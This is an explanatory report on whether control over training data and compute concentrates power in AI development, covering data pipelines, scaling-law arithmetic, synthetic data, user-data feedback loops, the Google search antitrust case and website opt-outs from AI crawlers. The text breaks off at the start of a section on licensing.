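# Control over training data and the concentration of power in AI development

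## What goes into an AI system, and what does it mean to control it?

Companies build today's most capable AI systems from two main inputs, training data and computing power. Training data is the text, images, recordings, human judgements and practice tasks from which an AI model learns. Engineers count computing power, or "compute", either in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in AI chips, the specialised processors that perform them. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, hold a large part of both inputs, and people disagree about whether these companies could gain lasting industrial and military power over everyone else. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, argue that data and compute now matter more to success than talent or clever design. They also report a sceptical view, from Abbott and Marar, that the barriers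 may be temporary because newcomers can use open data, better algorithms and synthetic data (data produced by a model or a simulation). Judging this dispute requires knowing what each input does and at which stage of building a model it is needed.

### From raw text to a running model

Most developers keep secret how they build their models, so a useful example is the family of language models for which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published nearly everything in *Olmo 3*. The models come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The larger one has 32 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that together make up the model. It is far less capable than frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time), but it went through the same broad stages that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,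 an evidence review that over 100 experts helped to write.

The Olmo team started with text from 104 snapshots of the public web from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages and gives the copies away. The snapshots contained 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, adult sites, garbled text and languages other than English cut this to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, under 4 percent of the original number. Software then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and the team repeated the best material up to seven times. They chose the proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures and comparing how well each one did. The final mix came to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), about three quarters of it from web pages and most of the rest from academic PDFs and computer code.

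Collecting and filtering training data mostly takes skilled labour. The raw pages cost next to nothing, but developers guard their methods for turning them into useful training data. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in the United Arab Emirates, developers disclose these data pipelines less often than any other part of development, even in open releases.

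Pre-training is the next step and the first long training run. The program processes a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and shifts its weights slightly so that the actual next token would have had a higher probability. It does this trillions of times. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo model, the run covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took about nine and a half days on 512 chips, then 35 days on 1,024. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, which gives 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²), or roughly 10²⁴ operations.

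Ettinger and colleagues put the cost from the start of training through evaluation of the finished model at $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 chips at $2 per chip-hour. This excludes the research that produced the recipe, so a team starting from nothing would spend a good deal more. Building the base model (the product of pre-training and two short follow-up stages) took over 90 percent of the compute.

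For frontier systems, the same stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Bengio and colleagues estimate that acquiring the resources for a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Large technology companies and specialised cloud firms usually own clusters of this size. Some developers own their chips, and others rent them.

A base model continues text. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant, in steps that use different data. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. Next, people or other models compare two answers, and training pushes the model towards the one they prefer. Finally, developers train the model on practice tasks with an automatic grader. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on another open model family, the grader checks a mathematical answer against the known solution, or runs code against tests and gives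 credit only if every test passes.

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that such tasks have spread well beyond mathematics. Suppliers build imitation spreadsheets, shopping sites and financial terminals, then write tasks for a model to carry out in them. The model tries each task many times, and training reinforces whatever worked. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing because there is no difference to learn from, so a useful task is one the model can complete only some of the time. Interviewees put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. The company Mechanize estimates that the compute for training on one task costs about $2,400, so compute may cost more than the task itself, even where human expertise matters most.

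Post-training therefore needs expert labour as well as compute. The actors who control that labour are the developers' own staff and contracting firms such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which can find and manage large numbers of specialists. Post-training also takes a growing share of the chips. After releasing Olmo 3, the team ran the graded-task stage for another 21 days on 224 chips and got a better model. That works out to a little over a tenth of the chip-hours of the main run. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used.

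Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Someone loads the weights onto chips, and each request occupies those chips for a while. "Reasoning" models, which produce long intermediate working before they answer, occupy them longer. A developer can keep the weights to itself and sell access over the internet, or release an open-weight model, which anyone may download. The weights are easy to move. The largest K2-Horizon model's weights take up 758 gigabytes, which fits on one consumer hard drive, though running the model requires a server with several AI chips. Whoever serves the users also sees what they ask and where the model fails, and this becomes training data for the next round of training.

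### Four kinds of training data

The public web is the largest source of training data and the one that most developers share, but what counts as public is not always clear. When the Olmo team gathered academic papers, its crawler followed sites' instructions for crawlers and did not bypass paywalls, but other developers could set different limits.

Licensed and private collections, such as newspaper archives, scientific journals, company documents and broadcasters' archived recordings, are not freely available. A developer gets access to them by owning them or making a deal with the owner.

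A third kind of data, which rivals cannot find by searching the web, comes from users and paid experts. Users produce data as a by-product of using a service, and the economists Jones and Tonetti note that in the United States the firm running the service normally owns what it collects. Barber and Denain mention that the coding-tool company Cursor can build training tasks from its users' work. Firms also commission data from experts, such as the graded tasks above.

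Governments and armies hold a fourth kind of data. Some of it is already public; the *K2-Horizon* corpus, for example, includes European Parliament proceedings and US patent office records. The rest, such as health and tax records, satellite images, and recordings from military sensors, is closed by law or secrecy, so a state may have data that no company can buy.

Synthetic data depends on the other kinds of data, because the model that generates it was trained on one of them. About 10 trillion of the tokens used to train K2-Horizon are synthetic. For the mathematical part, the team had two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, write solutions to about 250 million problems. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and here it let the team produce training data using compute and weights that other developers had published. It is harder to determine how much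 any of these kinds of data adds once a developer already has the public web.

### Excludable and rival

Economists call a resource excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. Suppliers of practice tasks, for example, sell some tasks to a single customer and keep the right to sell others to several laboratories. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive task costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. Buyers evidently think exclusion lasts long enough to be worth paying for.

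A resource is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. AI chips are rival because a chip busy with one job cannot do a second at full speed. The cluster that trained K2-Horizon also served other projects, so its scheduling software had to rank the jobs and interrupt some to let others run.

Unlike chips, the same medical records or driving data can be used by many firms at once without being used up, as *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) points out. The paper concludes that society may gain if data circulates widely, even after accounting for the loss of privacy, but that a firm has a reason to hoard its data if it fears a newcomer will displace it. So when data is scarce, it is usually because someone has restricted it by secrecy, contract or law, whereas chips are scarce because they are hard to make.

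| Resource | Excludable? | Rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Hardly, for the public web; yes for private collections, while they stay private | No |
| AI chips | Yes: someone has physical possession and can lock the door | Yes |
| Model weights | Yes while secret; no once published, and theft weakens it | No, though running them takes chips |
| Skilled people | Partly: pay and contracts hold them, but they can leave | Their working hours, yes; the know-how they carry, no |

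A model's weights condense the data, the compute and much of the skill that went into it. The owner pays an enormous fixed cost to produce them, but a thief can copy them in hours. After a theft, the owner still has the model and has lost only exclusivity, though that may have been most of the model's value. The thief still needs chips to use it. This mix of weights that can be copied and chips that can't is one reason to be careful about comparing AI with uranium, because any gram of uranium that one party holds is unavailable to everyone else.

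### Four meanings of control

People who say that a company or country "controls" AI resources may mean any of four things.

Control over an AI resource can mean four things. Owning it means that the chips, building or data set belong to you. Hosting it means that it sits on your territory, whoever owns it. Legal authority over it means that its owner has to obey your courts and regulators, wherever the resource is. The fourth meaning is the ability to cut others off, which requires none of the other three. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips (*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the policy institute IAPS). ASML could therefore keep new data centres from being filled with those chips, even if it owned no data centres itself.

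In a hypothetical case, a cloud company from country A builds a data centre in country B and rents it to a developer from country C. The company owns the chips. Country B hosts them, and can tax the building or cut its electricity. Country A has legal authority over the company and may be able to order it to drop the customer. The developer has trained a model there and owns the weights, but could lose access overnight. All four could truthfully claim some control of "the AI infrastructure", but they would have quite different powers in a dispute.

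Governments that want "sovereign AI" often find that controlling one part of a system does not give them control of the rest. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) repeats a distinction from Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute between jurisdiction over personal and government data, the location of hosting together with control of access, and broader national control over information systems. A government can have the first without the other two. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites empirical work which found that the location of data can make a country look more autonomous than it is, because autonomy also depends on ownership and supply chains. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) lists export controls (laws that forbid sales abroad or require a license for them), sanctions and the dominance of a few platforms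 as ways in which outsiders have already restricted access to compute.

How much a cut-off hurts depends on which input is withheld. A cloud company can end a rental at once. A ban on chip exports works more slowly, since chips that have already arrived keep running until they wear out or become outdated. A competitor that already has a copy of the data or weights keeps it, so the holder can refuse only the next version. Control over something only one party can use at a time is therefore much more durable than control over something that can be copied, though both are called control.

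### When control becomes concentrated power

In the rest of this report, concentration of power means that a few actors can decide for many without effective checks. A concentrated market does not meet this definition if such checks remain. Nvidia, the American chip designer, sells most of the world's AI chips, but it depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them, TSMC depends on ASML, and American law limits where Nvidia may sell. Because each can hurt the others, none of them can decide alone.

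Segal's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, describes something closer to the definition. Segal writes that technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or the moderation of online content, though he does not claim that this has happened. If such a state had no tolerable alternative supplier and no court to turn to, a company would in effect be setting its tax policy. Marty and Warin make a related point in the language of competition law. They call data and compute "quasi-essential", meaning that a rival without access to them can stay in the market, but with a worse product that customers find less attractive. This puts the rival at a real disadvantage, but it does not leave the rival at another company's mercy.

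Holding data and compute gives lasting power only under certain conditions. The holder must be able to keep them from rivals, and the rivals must lack a good enough substitute. Before rivals catch up, the holder must turn its lead into an advantage, in industry or in war, that others cannot easily refuse or resist. And no court, government, supplier or group of customers must be strong enough to stop the holder from using that advantage. A company that meets only some of these conditions may earn a great deal of money without ever being able to make decisions for anyone else.

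## How much advantage does exclusive training data give?

Rivals can usually find a good enough substitute for ordinary text that a company keeps to itself. A large developer already has so much text that an exclusive extra supply would improve its model very little, and researchers keep finding ways to get more out of a limited amount. The case for a data advantage is stronger for records that can only come from running a factory, a clinic or a laboratory.

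### What more text does for a model

Researchers measure a base model by its loss, which is the average penalty it pays for giving the actual next token a low probability. (The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better.) A model with more parameters, another word for weights, can store more patterns, and more tokens give it more examples to learn them from. Both use up compute, by the rule of six operations per weight per token:

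C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text.

Until 2022, most laboratories used extra compute to train larger models rather than to train on more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that when the size of a model doubles, the amount of training text should double too. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size trained on about a quarter of the text, and outperformed it on a wide range of tests.

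Suppose a developer applies that ratio to a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly 500 times the main Olmo 3 run. Putting D = 20N into the formula gives C = 120N², so

N = √(5 × 10²⁶ / 120) ≈ 2 × 10¹², and D = 20N ≈ 4.1 × 10¹³.

That is a model with 2 trillion parameters trained on 41 trillion tokens of text. Parameters and text grow in proportion, so the amount of text needed rises only with the square root of compute, and a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text.

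### How much public text there is

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and counts repeated training on the same text as extra tokens when the repetition is useful. The training run above would need about a seventh of the 300 trillion.

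Much of the stock is hard to reach, however. The underlying paper, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, since updated), estimates that Common Crawl holds 130 trillion tokens and the whole indexed web 510 trillion, before any filtering. It also estimates that, after removing duplicates, developers can use 10 to 40 percent of web text without much harm to the model. On those figures, Common Crawl would supply 13 to 52 trillion usable tokens, so a developer who relied on it alone might already have to repeat text to reach 41 trillion.

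Epoch AI gives an 80 percent chance that developers will start using the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032. In 2022 it forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It moved the date back because carefully filtered web pages turned out to train models better than hand-picked collections, and developers could usefully train a model on the same text several times. Similar findings could delay the newer date too.

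### What a doubling of text buys

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E is a floor set by the unpredictability of language, A/N^α is the extra loss from having too small a model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text.

Their published values for these constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the way they had trained Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, worked out why. They recovered 240 data points from a coloured chart in the original paper, fitted the formula again, and found that the original software had stopped searching for the best values too early. Rounding had made the published fit worse still. The corrected version is

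L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, as it should.

For the run with 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens, the three terms are 1.8172, 0.0252 and 0.0219, for a total loss of 1.8643. If the developer had another 41 trillion tokens of equally good text that nobody else has, training on all of it would take twice the compute. The last term would fall to 0.0170, and the total loss would fall by 0.26 percent. At Chinchilla's scale, doubling the tokens would have cut the loss by about 0.85 percent. Even unlimited text would cut the larger model's loss by only 1.2 percent.

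These percentages slightly understate the value of text, because most of the loss is a floor that no developer can get below. The doubling eliminates about a tenth of the loss that better training could still remove. A small change in loss also does not correspond simply to a change in what a model can do. The 0.26 percent is a rough figure, because the numbers are extrapolated from models of at most about 16 billion parameters, and the standard error on the floor alone, 0.03, is larger than the whole data term. The shape of the curve is more trustworthy. Each doubling removes about a fifth of the data term, which earlier doublings have already shrunk.

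For bulk text, the fitted curve shows diminishing returns to more data. This is hard to reconcile with Marty and Warin's argument that ten times more data or compute can produce disproportionate improvements, which gives the largest firms a reason to keep growing.

### What has changed since 2022

The 20-to-1 ratio is now mostly of historical interest, although nobody has refuted it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis against various disturbances and confirmed its advice. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, which predicts the loss of unseen runs more accurately in most of its tests. But the ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Companies also pay to run the model for their users, and a smaller model trained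 for longer costs less to run, so they use far more text per parameter than the ratio suggests. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter*.

| Model | Developer | Year | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3-70B | Meta | 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
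| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 2024 | 18 trillion | 248 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 484 |

The compute formula has to count only active parameters, because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. It is not obvious what the 20-to-1 rule would recommend for such a model.

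These habits make text scarcer. At Llama 3-70B's ratio, the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would use 134 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion. The larger figure exceeds the low end of Epoch AI's range for the entire stock of text. If developers kept training this way, they would need substitutes well before the Chinchilla calculation implies.

### Reading the same text again

The cheapest substitute for new text is old text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, compared two models of 8.7 billion parameters trained with the same compute. One read 178 billion different tokens once. The other read 44 billion tokens four times and finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of extra passes, their fitted rule for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth is

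D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)), with R* ≈ 15.

Training on the same text four times is worth about as much as training once on 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and the total never exceeds 16 times, however long training continues. A rival with a quarter of the leader's text can therefore nearly make up the difference by repeating it, if it has enough chips.

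Under the 2023 rule, extra passes over the same text eventually stop helping, but later work found that they can make the model worse, because it starts to memorise the text instead of learning from it. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty that grows with the number of passes and with the size of the model relative to its text. They then trained the model that each rule predicted would be best with 500 million tokens of text and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The 2023 rule led to a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes. The new rule led to one with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which lowered perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between) from 19.34 to 17.73.

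Better training methods also delay the harm from repeating text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used only 200 million tokens but set no limit on computing. Models trained with standard methods soon started to memorise the text. The team got further by greatly increasing weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and discourages memorising, and by ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimate that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. That estimate compares the limits the two methods would approach with endless compute, so no one has seen the full gain in a finished model.

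*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) examines how to divide a finite compute budget. With 100 million tokens of training data, an earlier recipe reached its best loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ operations and got worse with more compute. Adjusting the training settings to each model's size and adding more models to the ensemble lowered the loss to 3.27 with the same compute, and below 3.20 with ten times as much.

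All of this evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from small models and may not carry over to large ones. Baron and colleagues' largest model had 398 million parameters, and the 41-trillion-token run would use about 400,000 times as much text as their main experiment. If the results do carry over, they favor whoever has the most chips, because developers could use spare compute to make up for missing text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3 percent a year, while the compute used for pre-training quadruples each year.

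### Text written by models

Synthetic text is another substitute. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues had an existing model rewrite ordinary web pages in other styles, such as encyclopaedia prose or questions and answers. They then trained small models on both the originals and the rewrites. Training reached the same quality about three times faster, and with equal compute the models' perplexity on other collections of text improved by more than 10 percent. However, the rewriting model had itself been trained on a great deal of human text, and the largest model trained on the mixture had only 1.3 billion parameters.

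In 2025, Maini and colleagues at the data company DatologyAI reported larger gains in *BeyondWeb*. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on their synthetic text outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens from an older synthetic dataset. DatologyAI sells this kind of service, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence than the company's own result.

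*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024, is the best-known warning about synthetic text. Shumailov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text, trained a second model on the first one's output, and so on. After several generations the output had become repetitive nonsense. The damage was much milder when they kept a tenth of the original human text in each round. Unlike the researchers in the main experiment, developers keep their human text and discard bad synthetic text, so the result shows the danger of using synthetic text carelessly more than a limit on the method.

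Kim and colleagues found that a model could even learn from its own output. When they distilled a 300-million-parameter model into a new one of the same size, the new model outperformed its teacher. The teacher's output cannot have added any facts about the world, so the new model presumably drew more out of the 200 million tokens its teacher was trained on. Synthetic text can therefore help a developer make fuller use of the data it has, but it will not supply what is in somebody else's archive. Distilling a rival's model can bring a developer closer to the rival's knowledge, if nothing prevents it.

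In its 2024 update, Epoch AI judged that synthetic data reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. The 10 trillion synthetic tokens in K2-Horizon suggest that developers now rely on synthetic data much more widely.

### Tasks that grade themselves

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model shows how much automatically graded practice can improve a model. The company gave a base model problems with known answers and rewarded correct results, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

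In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues tested how much a model learns from practice tasks by giving an Alibaba model rewards at random. The model's score on a standard mathematics test still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little for the Llama and Olmo models they tested. At least in the Alibaba model, some of the gain from practice must have come from bringing out skills already learned from its pre-training text.

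Practice tasks are also limited by the need for an automatic grader. Nobody can write a short program that decides whether a legal brief is persuasive or a patient's treatment was wise, so these tasks need paid experts, whom a rival can also hire. Practice tasks let a developer make up for a shortage of data by spending money on labour and compute, which helps a well-funded newcomer but is little use to a poorly funded one.

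### Data that compute cannot replace

Some text is scarce because few people write it. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one web collection for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian leaves about 100 million tokens. The new training methods also help when text is scarce. In one test, Kim and colleagues continued training a model on specialised mathematical text, and an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than a model trained the ordinary way on all 73 billion. So a developer may need less of a scarce kind of data than people assumed, although it still needs some.

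Laboratory results are harder to supplement with synthetic data, because they record facts that rewriting existing data can't reveal. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank. Biologists had worked these out over half a century, often spending months on a single structure. DeepMind then added the model's own best predictions to the training data, but the model could make those predictions only because the measured structures existed. The data bank is public, so anyone with enough chips and skill could try to train a similar model, and several groups have. Drug companies hold more structures that they have never published. In 2025 AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and others agreed to train a shared model on theirs without showing the structures to one another. They evidently think their private structures contain information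 that the public ones lack.

Industrial records can be just as hard to replace. A turbine maker learns how its blades crack by running turbines for years, and a chip factory learns which small temperature changes ruin a batch from the batches it has lost. A newcomer can simulate a turbine, but the simulation will include only the faults its designers thought of. Records of much expert work are also hard to replace, because the finished contract or diagnosis may be available somewhere, but the discarded drafts and the reasons for discarding them stay inside the firm.

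Such data gives its owner a real advantage, but only in a narrow field. A turbine company's records will not help anyone build a better general assistant, and a competitor that has turbines will have records too. Pooling many such collections might produce something broader. Epoch AI thought pooling was unlikely for private messages, because they raise legal problems and are spread over several platforms whose owners have competing interests. Anyone who wants to collect the records of a hundred manufacturers faces the same obstacle.

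### Do more users make a better product?

Companies with many users might not need to buy or pool data. The argument is that users produce data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users, until no newcomer can catch up. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) includes access to data among four chokepoints that large technology firms could use against smaller AI developers.

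*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) sets out when such a loop would work. It distinguishes two ways of learning. A firm may use what it learns from one customer to improve the product for everybody, as a map service does with traffic reports, or for that customer alone, as a music service does. The second kind discourages customers from switching even to a rival with just as much data overall, because the rival has no data about them.

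In both cases, how long a lead lasts depends on the learning curve. The leader stays ahead if the product keeps improving with each additional customer, but a smaller rival soon gets close if the curve flattens early. Hagiu and Wright earlier gave the example of smart thermostats, which need only a few days to learn a household's habits, so the first company to sell them faced strong competitors within a few years. Driver-assistance systems are different because dangerous situations are rare, and each additional million miles can still contain a new one.

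The coding-tool company Cursor offers an example of the loop in AI. In September 2025 it reported that it had retrained its code-suggestion model using data on whether programmers accepted the suggestions. The model was handling over 400 million requests a day. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 percent more often. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how well a competitor with a tenth of the traffic would have done. If a tenth is enough to reach the point where more data adds little, the larger company's extra users give it little protection from competitors.

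The best-documented test of the loop is the US Justice Department's 2020 lawsuit against Google over web search. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, mainly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. He found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that it used them to improve its results. Google's argument that the benefit of more data tails off is plausible for common searches, but rivals can't learn from rare searches they never receive. In a sample of 3.7 million different search phrases, 93 percent had appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Microsoft's Bing.

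The court accepted that the loop exists. It also found that Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine. Google would have had less reason to spend so much on keeping users from trying rivals if it had expected its data to keep those rivals away.

In September 2025 Mehta declined to break up Google, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered the company to share part of its search index, and some data on how people use its results, with qualifying rivals. The order does not cover advertising data. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to delay the data sharing until the appeal was over. The Justice Department appealed in February because it wanted stronger measures. If rivals get the data and their results improve quickly, that will be good evidence that lack of data was holding them back. If their results improve but they still win few users, habit and default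 settings probably mattered more.

Mehta also wrote that generative AI had changed the case. ChatGPT had drawn hundreds of millions of people without starting from Google's store of search queries, by offering a different way to get an answer. A data loop protects a firm less against a new kind of product than against rivals making the same one.

### China's supposed data advantage

Around 2018 many people expected countries with more data to gain an advantage in AI. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee compared China's position in data to Saudi Arabia's in oil. Hundreds of millions of people in China were using their phones to pay for things, order meals and rent bicycles, and the companies running these services recorded what they did. Lee thought AI had moved from discovering new methods to applying known ones, so he expected the country with the most data to pull ahead.

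In *Much Ado About Data* (2019), an analysis for the think tank MacroPolo, Matt Sheehan argued that the number of users is a poor measure of a company's data advantage unless one also considers how much the company knows about each user, how good and varied the records are, and who can access them. Chinese apps often collected more data about each user, while American companies had more varied data because their users were spread around the world.

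Records of lunch orders help a company recommend meals, but the language models that came later learn mostly from public text, and much more of that text is in English than in Chinese. In recent Common Crawl snapshots, over 40 percent of pages are in English and about 5 percent are in Chinese. Chinese developers can download the English pages as easily as anyone else, and they do. The team behind Skywork-13B, a Chinese model from 2023, built a collection of 6 trillion tokens that was about half English. Epoch AI's figures also show no Chinese lead in the quantity of training data. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot trained the models in the table above on 14.8 to 18 trillion tokens, and Meta trained its 2024 models on 15 to 15.6 trillion. When DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed his company's difficulties in a 2024 interview, he named the American ban on advanced chips as the problem.

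The 2018 claim was wrong as a forecast about general AI models, although it may have been right about some products. Chinese face-recognition companies, for instance, had access to police cameras on a scale that few foreign rivals could match. A version of the claim could also prove right if factory records turn out to be the scarce data that matters. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. But the records from those robots belong to thousands of separate companies, and would become a national advantage only if someone persuaded or forced the companies to share them.

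## Can the holder of training data keep rivals from using it?

A factory that keeps its machine records on its own computers can withhold them from rivals as long as nobody steals or leaks them. But most valuable data eventually has to be shared with outsiders. Newspapers show their articles to readers, and AI laboratories let contractors see the answers they are grading. After that, the holder depends on contracts, the law or technical barriers to stop copies from spreading.

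Trade-secret law lets a company sue someone who takes its files, but it doesn't stop a rival from collecting similar records. A lawsuit also can't make people forget what they have already read. In 2017 the self-driving company Waymo sued Uber, claiming that an engineer had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before leaving to start a firm that Uber bought. Uber denied using any of Waymo's secrets and settled in 2018 by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million.

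Contracts bind only the people who agreed to them. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms of use did not bar Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data, from gathering public pages while logged out. Similarly, a data owner can sue a customer who passes on a licensed data set, but the contract alone usually gives the owner no claim against whoever receives the copy.

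### Websites that refuse AI crawlers

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask certain crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) to stay out, but crawlers can ignore it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked these files across 14,000 web domains behind three widely used text collections. The share of text from sites that completely refused at least one of the main AI or archive crawlers rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 percent in April 2024. For the largest and best-maintained sites, it had reached 20 to 33 percent. Far more sites object in their terms of service, which ruled out crawling or AI use for 45 percent of the text in one collection, but most crawlers ignore those terms.

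Later surveys count websites instead of text, so their figures don't continue this series. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6 percent of the million most visited sites refused OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, in 2025, as did 25.2 percent of the top thousand sites and 34.2 percent of news outlets. The biggest news sites refuse most often. In January 2026, *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that 79 percent of almost 100 leading British and American news sites refused at least one training crawler. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, surveys a wider group of about 500 publishers. In its late-2026 figures, published in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, 38.1 percent refused GPTBot and half refused no AI crawlers.

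A developer that obeys websites' requests not to crawl them loses a disproportionate amount of reliable text. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0 percent of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests from 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied with sites' refusals. Others may not. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, recounts Cloudflare's accusation that the search company Perplexity fetched pages from sites that had refused its crawler. Refusals also don't remove existing copies. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) suggests that many owners objected only after Common Crawl had archived their pages. Anyone can still download that archive, so a newcomer mostly misses what these sites have published since they began refusing crawlers.

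Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a developer gives up by complying with websites' opt-outs. They trained one small model on a filtered web collection and another on the same collection without any site that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025, which left 8 percent fewer tokens. The first model averaged 42.5 percent on ten tests of general knowledge, and the second averaged 42.8 percent. Removing 1,158 news publishers altogether also made almost no difference, partly because other sites republish the news. Documents sharing a long passage with the New York Times website made up 0.354 percent of the full collection and 0.267 percent of the compliant one.

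Medicine was an exception, since leaving out the major publishers did measurable harm there. The models were also small, at 1.5 billion parameters, and scored 32 percent on a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets about 25, so they may have been too weak to show the full effect of the missing data. Still, in *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied a similar filter to the training data for a much larger open model, so compliance is at least practical.

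Website owners can also block crawlers at the network level, which is harder to ignore than a request. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for over 20 percent of the web, offers this to its customers. For sites that joined on or after 15 September 2026, it blocks training crawlers by default on pages that carry advertising (Cloudflare, 2026). But Chowdhury points out that no web protocol can control what a recipient does with a page once a server has delivered it.

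Google is better placed than its rivals to collect data from websites. According to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Google supplies about 88 percent of referral visits to websites and uses the same crawler for search and for some AI products. A site that blocks this crawler disappears from Google's results. They estimate that Google can therefore see about twice as much information as leading AI companies. All three work for Cloudflare, which sells blocking tools, so the estimate deserves some caution. Tobitt notes that Google lets sites opt out of having their pages used for its Gemini chatbot, but that doesn't cover the AI summaries in its search results.

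### Who can afford a licence

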